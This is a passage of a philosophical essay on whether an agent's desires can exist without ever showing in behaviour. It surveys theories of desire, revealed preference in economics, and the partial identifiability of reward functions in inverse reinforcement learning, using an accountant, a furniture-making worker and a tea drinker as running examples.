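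Even if Putnam is right that X-worlders who could never convert can be in pain, it doesn't follow that a state that never affects action can be a desire. Most people would agree that anyone who feels agony is in pain, whatever they do, but it is much less obvious that some inner state of the accountant's would be *wanting to leave* whatever she did. That conclusion requires the further premise that wanting, like hurting, consists in something other than its influence on behaviour, and a person can accept Putnam's view of pain while rejecting this premise.

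Putnam's super-spartans want to cry out but always suppress the urge "by an effort of will". The example can't support the claim that a desire can exist without showing in behaviour, because Putnam assumes that claim. He adds in a note that knowing a creature prefers A to B isn't enough to predict its behaviour without also knowing its other preferences and beliefs. That is plausible, but the preference might still make a difference to behaviour given *some* combination of other preferences and beliefs, whereas a blocked desire makes no difference given any combination the agent could come to have through experience.

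### Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure

Pleasure-based theories supply the missing premise. On a simple version, an agent desires $p$ if and only if it is disposed to feel pleased when $p$ seems true and displeased when $p$ seems false. This makes desire much more like pain, because both states are defined by how they feel.

The philosopher Galen Strawson illustrated the idea in 1994 with the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and sensations but no means of behaving, and Strawson stipulates that they aren't even disposed to behave. They are pleased when the sun comes out and disappointed when it rains, so it is natural to say that they want sunshine. If they do, their desires make no difference to their behaviour, since a Weather Watcher who loved rain would also do nothing.

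Defenders of the action-based theory can answer that the Weather Watchers only *wish* for sunshine. People distinguish wishing from wanting, often by whether the person would do anything about it. Defenders could also say that the Weather Watchers would be disposed to act if they were able to. Strawson replies that this gives them only a disposition to acquire a disposition. According to Milligan, *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (Smith 1998) treats the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one as a quibble. Smithies defends Strawson by arguing that if the Weather Watchers came to believe that prayer could bring sunshine, their feelings would give them a reason to pray, even if they were never moved to do it.

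If a state that never affects action is only a wish, then the accountant only wishes to leave, although leaving would take just one letter. And a Weather Watcher who longs for sun and gets rain every day of his life seems worse off for it, whether the longing is called a wish or a desire. Calling these states wishes therefore leaves open whether a machine built to help people should take the hidden ones into account.

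Smithies also argues for the pleasure-based theory from self-knowledge. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how the thought feels. You don't have to infer it from your behaviour, as you would for someone else. He adds a case from David Lewis, of a madman whose pain feels like anyone else's but makes him hold his hand in the flame instead of pulling it out. The action-based theory implies that he wants the pain to continue. Smithies finds it more plausible that he wants it to stop, in which case his behaviour is evidence for the opposite of what he wants.

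The simple version of the theory has trouble accounting for desires that end once you believe they will or won't be satisfied. Smithies imagines Charlotte, who wants to watch a game of bossaball again but loses interest as soon as she believes that she will, or that she won't, so she is never pleased or displeased about it. He therefore amends the theory to say that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it *when you imagine it*.

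That deals with Charlotte's case but counts daydreams as desires. A man may love to imagine abandoning his work and family to live alone in the woods, and be sure that he doesn't want to. Smithies insists that he does want to, a little, and that saying so sounds wrong only because listeners take it to mean that he wants it enough to act. Another objection is that pleasure seems to be an effect of desire. People are pleased because they got what they wanted, and an effect can't be the same thing as its cause.

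If a pleasure-based theory is true, the accountant can have a blocked desire to leave, provided that she never shows her feelings about it either. Her filter has to hide every smile at the thought of a workshop. She would probably be like an X-worlder, who knows what he feels but never tells anybody.

### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder holds that an agent desires $p$ if and only if it uses representations of $p$ to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process in which rewards change how the agent responds in future. He argues for this partly on scientific grounds. He and the philosopher Carolyn Morillo agree that a single brain system, which releases dopamine, causes the actions, the feelings and some of the thoughts that people associate with desire. Morillo identifies this system's activity with pleasure. Schroeder thinks that pleasure is only one of its effects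 and that its output is a learning signal, so he identifies desire with whatever triggers that signal.

On Schroeder's theory, desire requires neither action nor feeling. A creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, being bothered by clouds or being inclined to do anything about the weather, as long as its representations of sunshine drove the right kind of learning. Critics find this hard to believe, since people don't learn the word "desire" by hearing about learning signals. Schroeder's defenders can reply that people ordinarily identify desire only by its usual effects, and that science may find that desire can exist without those effects.

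The theory therefore permits blocked desires, but it would be hard for a person to have one, because learning tends to change what people do later. Suppose the accountant's brain treats news of a colleague's resignation as a reward. The reward should strengthen whatever she did just before hearing the news, such as opening the staff newsletter, and a patient observer might notice that she now opens it sooner. To keep the desire blocked, her filter would have to confine the learning to her private thoughts and stop those thoughts from affecting her behaviour.

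### Masks inside the agent

Smith's action-based theory may also have room for blocked desires, because a disposition can exist while something stops it from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break if someone drops it. Philosophers call the foam a *mask*. Eric Schwitzgebel uses this idea against Putnam in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017). He imagines a planet whose inhabitants keep its only patch of water pure with membranes and beams that stop anything from dissolving. Sugar is still soluble there. The X-worlders' determination to hide their pain likewise stops a disposition from showing, so their existence is no objection to defining a mental state by its dispositions. Schwitzgebel himself defines belief and other attitudes this way, though not pain, and he counts dispositions to think and feel as well as to behave.

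Perhaps the accountant is disposed to leave and her filter masks the disposition. But her filter is inside her, whereas the foam that masks a glass's fragility is outside the glass. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this difference is decisive. Joon can't digest lactose, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his milky drinks. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body produces lactase naturally, and we would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, not that his intolerance is masked. Handfield and Bird would allow an exception for temporary masks, such as a glass of milk that protects someone's stomach from lemon juice, but the accountant's filter lasts for life. If they are right, she has no disposition to leave, and so no desire to leave on Smith's theory.

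They also stress the need to specify which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the pile together with its control rods and a working fail-safe mechanism is not. Similarly, in the loose-wires story, agent A may be disposed to pursue Y even though A and B together are not. Whether the accountant has the disposition therefore depends on whether "she" includes the filter, and people ordinarily attribute desires to a whole person.

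Complete paralysis makes this conclusion harder to accept. A man who can never again move or speak can surely want water, even though the cause of his paralysis is inside him and permanent. Milligan avoids the problem by counting a disposition to *try* as a disposition to act. A blocked state would then count as a desire if its filter operates between trying and moving, but the accountant's would not, because she never tries.

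Lauren Ashwell, by contrast, argues in *Desires and Dispositions* (2009) that a single object can have conflicting dispositions, and that a person with conflicting desires does. Someone who wants coffee for the taste but also wants to refrain so that she can sleep is, according to Ashwell, disposed to drink it and also disposed not to. *Conflicts of Desire* argues against the common assumption that a person's mental states produce behavioural dispositions only as a package, after any conflicts between them have been settled. On Ashwell's view, feeling torn reflects a real conflict between dispositions. The accountant could then be disposed to leave even though another part of her always prevents it.

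But the coffee drinker presumably gives in on some evenings, or would if she had nothing to get up for. Her case therefore supports conflicting dispositions that each show in some circumstances, which is enough for a concealed desire but not for a blocked one. For a blocked desire, one might imagine that a surgeon removes the accountant's filter and adds nothing, and she then resigns. She presumably had the disposition to leave all along, since it is hard to see where a new one could have come from. Her policy doesn't include this case, because it covers what she would do after anything she might observe, and losing part of her brain is not an observation.

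This argument can imply that people have desires they don't seem to have. If a surgeon removed a bank clerk's conscience, the clerk might steal from the till. Yet few people would conclude that honest clerks want to steal and that their consciences mask the desire. Handfield and Bird raise a similar difficulty about arithmetic. A man who means to add 189 and 277 forgets to carry and answers 456 instead of 466. If he was disposed to give both answers, something has to determine which disposition shows the rule he was following. In the accountant's case, something has to make the state behind the filter what she wants and the filter merely an obstacle.

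Pleasure-based theories face the same dispute. Smithies describes Barbara, who is depressed and feels nothing while watching a game, but asks the barman to leave it on in case she starts to enjoy it. He says her depression masks her disposition to feel pleasure. If the depression lasted her whole life, Handfield and Bird's principle would imply that she had no such disposition. On Smithies's theory, she would then have no desire to watch, even though she kept asking for the game.

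### Which theories allow which desires

Functionalists say that a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual roles, such as prompting action, causing pleasure and directing attention. A state that no longer influences behaviour might therefore still be a desire. Interpretationists hold that to have a desire is to behave in ways best interpreted as showing it, so a state that never affects behaviour cannot be one.

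| What makes a state a desire | Concealed desires? | Blocked desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get the thing now | No | No |
| A disposition to act, if lasting internal masks remove it (Handfield and Bird) | Yes | No, unless trying counts as acting |
| A disposition to act, if it can coexist with an opposing one (Ashwell) | Yes | Yes, if the opposing one may always win |
| The function of producing action | Yes | Yes |
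| A discoverable difference in behaviour (Hocutt) | Yes | No |
| A disposition to feel pleasure | Yes | Yes, if the feelings never show |
| Driving reward-based learning | Yes | Yes, if the learning never shows |
| Playing enough of desire's usual roles | Yes | Possibly |
| Being the best interpretation of behaviour | Yes | No |

A perfect brain scan wouldn't end these disagreements. Suppose it showed that the accountant enjoys imagining her resignation, that this pleasure drives no learning, and that a permanent filter keeps the pleasure from affecting anything she does. Even if they both accepted these findings, Smithies would say that she wants to leave and Schroeder would say that she doesn't.

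## The case that behaviour is enough

Some philosophers and economists argue that once an observer can predict everything the accountant would do and say, there is no further fact about what she wants, or at least none that a science of choice can use. They therefore think it would be a mistake to look inside her to find out what she wants, as Smithies and Schroeder would both do.

### Desires as what makes prediction work

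Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus. It is an internal fact about a person, so physiologists could in principle find out whether you believe there is milk in the fridge even if you lied about it. On the second, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and whether you have it depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett draws on both views, arguing that beliefs and desires are objective but that an observer can detect them only by using a certain strategy for predicting behaviour. On his account, the only evidence that they exist is that the strategy works.

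In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. People do this with each other all day, usually successfully. It also works on chess computers and, Dennett says, on clams. He holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

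Dennett's best argument that behaviour is enough involves Martians who can calculate the path of every particle but have never heard of beliefs or desires. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone to her husband and predicts that he will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and they can't see how the Earthling managed without one. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says that patterns in human affairs hold despite physical variations "that might as well be considered random". For example, if the husband's usual road is closed, he'll take another one. The Martians miss this pattern even though they know all the physics. A follower of Dennett could say that someone who hopes to find desires with a brain scanner will miss it too.

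An observer first assumes that an agent has the desires anyone ought to have, such as for food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will bring these about. Attributing a bizarre or harmful desire requires a special explanation. Speech lets the observer attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could tell just by watching a man that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette, but he can say so, and Dennett considers what a person says freely the best evidence of what they want.

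Speech can also make a desire more precise. A diner who orders baked beans doesn't want any particular number of them. If the waiter asked how many, the diner would have to name a number, and would then want that many. A scientist who searched the diner's brain before the question wouldn't find a preferred number, because there wasn't one yet.

The intentional stance can account for concealed desires. If the accountant would resign after a lottery win, an observer who thinks she wants to leave will predict this, and one who thinks she loves her job will not. But if her desire to leave is blocked, an observer who credits her with it would expect her to resign, and so must also credit her with a filter that stops the desire from ever affecting her behaviour. This explanation is longer than saying she is content, and it yields exactly the same predictions.

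Dennett discusses a similar case, a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This "explains" why the lectern doesn't move, but everybody already knew it wouldn't. Because the attribution adds no predictive power, Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer. His view implies that the accountant doesn't have her idle desire either. Unlike the lectern, she has plenty of desires that do help to predict what she does, and somement might argue that she can also have one that doesn't. But if the success of the strategy is the only evidence that a desire exists, nothing could ever count in favour of this one.

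### Lewis's Karl

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything in his brain, and must work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis argues that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies certain constraints. One of these is rationality. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpretation should give him beliefs and desires that make raising it sensible.

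Too many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. Karl might raise his arm because he wants a taxi and believes that drivers stop for a raised arm, or because he hates taxis and believes that a raised arm keeps them away. Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity, on which Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life. Someone who had spent years watching taxis stop for people with raised arms wouldn't think that the gesture repelled them. (Whether such constraints can narrow the possibilities to one is both a mathematical and a philosophical question.) Lewis also says that beliefs should normally show in what a person is disposed to say, though he found it harder to state a matching rule for desires.

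So far, there is little reason to attribute a blocked desire to Karl, since it doesn't make his behaviour more rational. But in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. He now said that Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone wouldn't include that desire.

Lewis's analogy is a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain state of the hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what the state causes. A calculator with a manufacturing defect can get into the same state, but the state doesn't have its usual effects. Someone who studied only this machine would have no reason to think that the state stored a number. But Lewis says the number is still in register 17, because the machine is a 58C.

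Suppose the accountant's brain is in a state that makes most people look for another job, but the filter stops it from having that effect in her. On Lewis's revised view, she wants to leave, even though no one interpreting only her own behaviour would conclude that she does. An observer could discover this only by examining her brain and comparing what they found with how other people in that state behave. Lewis's later interpretationism therefore allows blocked desires.

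This view allows blocked desires only as exceptions, however. If the state failed to move most people, it would no longer be the desire to leave, just as a hardware state that never stored a number in any 58C wouldn't count as storing one in the defective machine. The view therefore rules out a desire that everybody blocks. The comparison also depends on which group she belongs to. Among human beings generally, her state may be a wish to leave, but among people with filters like hers it does nothing. Lewis admits that there may be no single right group, and says that the person's attitudes are indeterminate where different groups give conflicting answers.

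Some readers will find it odd that what the accountant wants should depend on what happens in other people's heads, and Lewis did too. He wanted to respect both the idea that her desires are intrinsic to her and the idea that a mental state can occasionally fail to play its usual causal role. He saw no way to accept both in full, so he offered his view as a compromise.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold an hour of typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have written out every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Block thought that this machine, which does nothing but look up replies, had about as much intelligence as a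 toaster.

The machine could ask for a day off, argue for it when refused, and drop the subject once it was granted. We can predict all of this very well by taking the intentional stance, so by Dennett's definition the machine has beliefs and wants a day off. Yet nothing inside it seems capable of wanting anything.

Nobody could build such a lookup table. If the judge makes thirty remarks in the hour, and could sensibly say any of a thousand things each time, the table has to cover $1000^{30}$, or $10^{90}$, sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real machine that talked like this would therefore have to work out its answers somehow, so a good conversation would be excellent evidence of thought. But Dennett's claim is about what having beliefs and desires *is*, so it must also hold for machines that nobody could build.

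Others say that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers, who had to think through every reply, and that any desires the machine expresses are theirs too. This seems right about the machine as Block describes it. But people who think behaviour is enough can't use this argument, because it depends on where the machine's table of replies came from. An identical table formed by accident would have no programmers.

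A determined interpretationist can accept the conclusion and say that the machine does want a day off. Lewis doesn't have to, because his observer knows all the physical facts, and Lewis is looking for the belief "in the head" that brain states and their causal roles determine. Block's machine has only a place in a table, which fully accounts for its next remark. It has no separate state of wanting a day off that could combine with different beliefs to produce different actions.

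If Block is right, an agent's policy doesn't settle whether it wants anything at all, but that doesn't show that anyone has a blocked desire. A defender of behaviour could require that an agent's actions come from reasoning, check this once by looking inside, and then hold that the agent's desires are the ones its reasoning uses. Block's machine would fail this check. The accountant would pass, but her blocked wish to leave still wouldn't count as a desire, because it plays no part in the reasoning that leads her to act.

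### Preferences as consistent choices

Economists reached a similar position for different reasons. By the 1930s most of them thought that utility couldn't be measured, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without it, using only what people choose. The idea became known as revealed preference theory. Its basic rule is that someone who chooses A when B is available should never choose B when A is available.

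Suppose that a canteen serves some or all of three dishes, and two diners choose as follows.

| On offer | Consistent diner | Inconsistent diner |
|---|---|---|
| Pie, soup, salad | Pie | Soup |
| Pie, soup | Pie | Pie |
| Pie, salad | Pie | Pie |
| Soup, salad | Soup | Soup |

The consistent diner's choices fit a ranking with pie at the top and salad at the bottom. The other diner chooses soup over pie from one menu and pie over soup from another, so no ranking of the three dishes fits both choices. A column of this table can be filled in 24 ways, and only six of them fit a ranking, so someone who chose at random would break the rule three times out of four. A person's choices can therefore show that the theory is false of them, even though the theory includes nothing about what goes on in their head.

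Samuelson's rule checks only whether two choices contradict each other, so it can miss a cycle, such as a diner picking pie over soup, soup over salad, and salad over pie. Hendrik Houthakker dealt with this in 1950 by ruling out cycles of any length.

For a perfectly consistent diner, exactly one ranking fits the choices, and anyone who knows the choices can write it down. Whether the ranking is anything more than a summary of those choices is a separate question. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two claims that both go by the name "revealed preference". The first, about evidence, is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second, about what exists, is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices, or at least that economics should treat them that way. An economist can accept the first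 claim and reject the second. The word "revealed" even suggests this position, since choices would presumably reveal something other than themselves.

### Mindless economics

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer accept both claims in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They reject brain data because economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so nothing found in a brain can refute them. If a scan showed that shoppers process price and taste in different brain regions, the theory that shoppers choose consistently would be unaffected. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer also count two theories as one if they imply the same choices, so brain data can't help decide between them. And they don't think economics has a "therapeutic" role, so in their view it isn't the economist's job to find out whether people would be happier choosing differently.

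This is a good reason not to read a utility function as a description of neurons, but a weaker reason to ignore neurons. Some brain recordings help predict what people will choose later, so they are evidence about choice, which is the subject of economics as Gul and Pesendorfer define it. Dietrich and List add that sciences don't normally fix their evidence in advance. Biologists, for example, started using microscopes even though earlier biologists hadn't. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists dig up broken pots to learn how people lived.

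### What choices leave out

Amartya Sen's best-known counterexample is a dinner guest who likes large apples. Offered a large, a medium and a small one, he politely takes the medium. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small. He has chosen medium over small and then small over medium, which breaks Samuelson's rule, but his choices make sense because he doesn't want to be the person who took the biggest apple.

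As Dietrich and List explain, several theories fit the choices of the guest in Sen's example, who passes up the largest apple. He might really prefer a medium apple when that leaves a larger one for somebody else. He might want the largest but obey a rule of manners, or he might only want his hosts to think well of him. His choices at the table don't distinguish these theories, but an honest answer about his reasons probably would. So might what he does when alone in the kitchen, where a man who cared only about his hosts' opinion would take the large apple. His desire for it is concealed at the table, so Sen's example is a reason to collect more kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is insufficient.

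The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Suppose the accountant stays because she wrongly thinks she would lose her pension if she resigned. An observer who knows that her pension is safe will conclude that she prefers accountancy to leaving with a full pension, but she has never knowingly turned down that option. If preferences were just choices, her beliefs wouldn't matter. Hausman also notes that game theory relies on preferences between outcomes that a player never gets to choose between. For example, a chess player prefers some of her opponent's replies to others, but her opponent chooses which one to play.

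### The recent defences

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes part of Hausman's point. Economists must describe people's options in a way that fits what they believe. The accountant turned down resigning *and losing her pension*, and her choice does reveal that she preferred staying to that. Thoma thinks economists can accept this role for beliefs and still treat preference as only a pattern of choice. Christopher Clarke similarly argues that "preference" is a technical term in economics, meaning only that someone would choose one thing over another in certain circumstances, which can include what they believe.

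Choices have so many different causes that it is useful for a theory to leave them unspecified. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that people choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation and after long thought, and that researchers have applied the same mathematics to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases without explaining how the person or animal decides.

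Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models don't look much like desires. Ordinarily we say that someone wants coffee, but she may drink tea before an important meeting to steady her nerves. To be consistent across such choices, a ranking has to use very specific options, such as coffee in the morning on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Hardly anyone has a separate attitude to each of those. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends finding the patterns in people's choices first, and only then asking which mental states best explain them. She expects that these states will usually be simpler than the preferences in the model.

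Another complaint about revealed preference theory is that it explains nothing. If preferring pie just means choosing it, then "she chose pie because she prefers it" means only that she chose pie because she chooses pie. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Kate Vredenburgh (2020) replies that this complaint assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, science explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns. A ranking of ten dishes does this rather well, since it determines what someone will choose from each of the 1,013 possible menus of two or more of those dishes.

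Critics reply that functionalists can also leave the causes of choice in a black box, because they specify only what a preference does, not how the brain does it. Thoma's way of describing options also seems to bring motives back in. She would include a feature such as the lost pension if a person's belief in it changes what they choose. But the features that change people's choices are the ones they care about, so the economist still has to find out what people care about, whatever it is called in the model.

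Another objection concerns cause and effect. If someone pushes the consistent diner's hand so that she ends up with salad, she will still pick pie tomorrow, because the push changed one choice but not whatever produces her choices. To change the whole pattern, someone would have to change something in her. This is a serious problem for anyone who says both that preferences are choices and that they cause choices. Vredenburgh can avoid it by settling for unification, but then her theory doesn't explain why the pattern holds, which most people who ask what someone prefers would like to know.

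Hausman thinks that anyone who appeals to what people *would* choose has already conceded that behaviour alone is not enough. A claim about what the diner would choose tomorrow is a claim about a disposition she has today, and he regards a disposition to choose based on one's beliefs as a mental state. His objection is persuasive, but it leaves the two sides closer than either suggests, because both now accept that there are facts about choices nobody ever makes.

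### Preferences as real as electrons

Dietrich and List go further than these critics and argue that preferences are as real as electrons. Physicists see only a trail of condensed vapour in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theory of the trail includes them. The best theories of how people choose include preferences and beliefs, or at least things that play those roles. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these are real too, unless they have a separate reason to doubt the theories.

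But Dietrich and List don't want to replace preferences with brain processes. When a cat walks into the kitchen as its owner starts cooking, we can explain this by saying that it wants to eat and thinks there is food there. If its owner carries the food into the living room, the same explanation predicts that the cat will follow. If we had explained the cat's behaviour by its neurons, we would have to start again almost from scratch. Dietrich and List accept that physical facts determine all other facts, but deny that a physical explanation is always best. They would use brain data to help choose between psychological theories. They suggest that Gul and Pesendorfer's argument supports "brainless economics", and that the two mistook it for an argument for mindless economics.

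The comparison with electrons gives us good reason to believe in preferences that explain choices, but much less reason to believe in the accountant's blocked desire. Physicists accept electrons because they have observable effects. A completely blocked desire has no effect on anything the accountant does, so no theory of her choices would need to include it. If a theory of her feelings or her brain, for example, did need to include it, Dietrich and List's reasoning would support believing in it, but that theory would have to come from outside economics.

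### Denying blocked desires and leaving them out

Dennett's position is the only one in this section that implies nobody has a blocked desire. Lewis's original constraints give an observer no reason to attribute one, but his later view allows that unusual people may have them. Dietrich and List leave the matter open, since they are willing to treat motivating action as a typical sign of a preference rather than as what makes something a preference.

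Revealed preference theory leaves out desires that never affect a choice, but it doesn't deny that they exist. It does imply that there are no blocked *preferences*, but that follows from how its defenders use the word. Thoma thinks that people have desires behind their choices and wants economists to look for them. Dietrich and List don't suppose that even Gul and Pesendorfer doubt the existence of mental states outside their work.

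Economists can reasonably draw the line there if they want to forecast how many people will change jobs next year. The accountant won't change jobs, whatever she secretly wants. But Russell's machine is supposed to give people what they want, so its designers can't ignore her desire just because it makes no difference to the forecast. They would need to agree with Dennett that the desire doesn't exist, or have some other reason to think it doesn't matter.

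## What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

In Christiano's thought experiment, an observer knows an agent's whole policy and tries to work out what the agent wants. Computer scientists and economists have studied a mathematical version of this problem, asking which reward functions could have produced a given policy. The reward function is *identifiable* if only one could have produced the policy, or if the candidates differ only in ways that don't matter. How well the observer can infer the reward function depends mostly on what they already know about the planner, which turns the agent's rewards into actions.

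Some of the ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to give someone the option she prefers. A woman who gets 2 units of reward from tea and 1 from coffee will choose tea, and she would also choose it if the numbers were 20 and 10, or 102 and 101. Multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes neither her ranking of the drinks nor her choices between gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as unproblematic. It matters more when a machine must decide which of two people gets the only cup of tea, because the machine has to compare the size of her reward with the size of the other person's.

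### When choices have lasting effects

The ambiguity gets worse once a choice affects what the agent can do later. Consider a worker who decides every January whether to spend the year in accountancy or making furniture. A year of accountancy is worth 5 to her and a year of furniture making is worth 3. She gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so her discount factor, $\gamma$, is 0.9. Staying in accountancy forever is then worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, or 50 in total, while making furniture forever is worth 30.

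Now choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, which here is the trade she was in last year, and define a new reward function by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is her action and $s'$ is the state it leads to. Computer scientists call this *potential shaping*. It pays her $\gamma\Phi$ for the state she enters each year and takes back $\Phi$ the year after. Setting $\Phi$ to 30 for accountancy and 0 for furniture gives the following.

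| The year's move | $R$ | Change | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in accountancy | 5 | 27 − 30 = −3 | 2 |
| Accountancy to furniture | 3 | 0 − 30 = −30 | −27 |
| Furniture to accountancy | 5 | 27 − 0 = 27 | 32 |
| Stay in furniture | 3 | 0 | 3 |

$R$ describes a woman who prefers accountancy to making furniture. $R'$ describes one who prefers making furniture, by 3 to 2, but finds leaving accountancy so painful and joining it so thrilling that she ends up there anyway. Every plan that starts from accountancy is worth exactly 30 less under $R'$ than under $R$. Every plan that starts from furniture is worth the same under both, because the 27 she gains on entering accountancy is cancelled by the 30 she loses a year later, which is worth 27 after discounting. The ranking of plans from either starting point is therefore the same under $R$ and $R'$, and the two women behave identically.

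They also make the same mistakes. Suppose each woman picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and chooses well afterwards. Under both reward functions, and from either trade, $Q$ is 2 lower for furniture than for accountancy, so with $\beta = 1$ both women choose furniture about 12% of the time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. For agents who err in this noisy way, shaping accounts for all of them except some changes that involve chance. For agents who never err, many more changes have no effect on behaviour. An observer who knows how an agent makes mistakes therefore learns more from watching it than from watching one that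 makes none, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much better the best action is, as well as which action is best.

The worker's policy can't determine her rewards because the table has four of them, while her policy consists of only two numbers, the probability that she chooses accountancy from each trade. This leaves two quantities undetermined. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove the general version. For any set of figures for how good the agent's prospects are in each state, exactly one reward function gives the agent those prospects and the observed policy. Watching the worker for longer wouldn't help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the reward remains ambiguous up to shaping however rich the data.

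### Repairing the ambiguity with a second setting

The observer can learn more by seeing how the same desires affect behaviour under different conditions. Suppose a second worker has the same rewards as the first but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. If those rewards are $R$, she also chooses furniture 12% of the time. If they are $R'$, the gain of 27 for entering accountancy no longer cancels the loss of 30 a year later, because she discounts that loss to 15. Accountancy is then ahead by 14 instead of 2, and she chooses furniture about once in 1.2 million years. After watching her for a few decades, the observer could probably tell which reward function the two women share.

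Changing the environment can do the same job as changing the discount factor. Let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\tilde T$ and $\tilde\gamma$ be the probabilities and the discount factor in the second setting. Cao and colleagues call two settings *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

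can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in all states. Roughly, this means that no shaping could go unnoticed in both settings at once. They prove that the policies from two such settings determine the reward function up to a constant, unless no reward function fits both. That second outcome is useful too, since it tells the observer that an assumption was wrong. Perhaps the two workers don't want the same things.

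In practice, the two settings need to differ a good deal. If they are nearly alike, a small error in estimating how often the worker chooses furniture can become a large error in the estimate of her rewards. The theorem also assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action, but people often care about how things turn out.

Suppose a woman takes a bus that is on time half the time. Being on time is worth 4 to her, while being late and walking are both worth 0, so the bus is worth 2 on average. An observer who knows only how reliably she takes it could equally conclude that being on time is worth −6 and being late is worth 10, which also averages 2. If the bus starts running on time nine days in ten, its value to her rises to 3.6, but an observer who had drawn that conclusion would calculate −4.4 and expect her to start walking. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function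 that fits someone's behaviour perfectly in one environment can imply anything at all about actions whose effects are different in another.

Watching her ride the punctual bus would resolve this ambiguity by ruling out the strange theory. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, reports a proof that if an observer has seen varied enough environments, what they learn will carry over to new ones, even though the reward function isn't fully identified.

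### When nobody knows the planner

All these repairs assume the observer knows the agent's planner, including its discount factor and how noisily it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has to infer the planner too.

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. The observer knows her whole policy, and so also knows that she pays extra for tea, walks further for it and says she prefers it. Three explanations fit her behaviour.

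| Her reward | Her planner | What she does | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee −1 | Does whatever scores highest | Chooses tea | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee 1 | Does whatever scores lowest | Chooses tea | Coffee |
| Everything 0 | Follows her policy whatever the reward | Chooses tea | Either |

The middle row describes a woman who wants coffee but always acts against that desire, even in how she answers when asked what she would like. This theory is ridiculous, but it predicts everything she does and says as well as the sensible one does. Observing her in a new café or after a price change can't refute it, because all three pairs reproduce her whole policy exactly.

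Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, although it does rule out some combinations of reward function and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

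A machine can't avoid the problem by hedging. This follows from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the difference between what the machine achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. If the machine brings coffee to the woman in the top row, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1 whether she wants tea or coffee, and no policy for choosing her drink can guarantee less.

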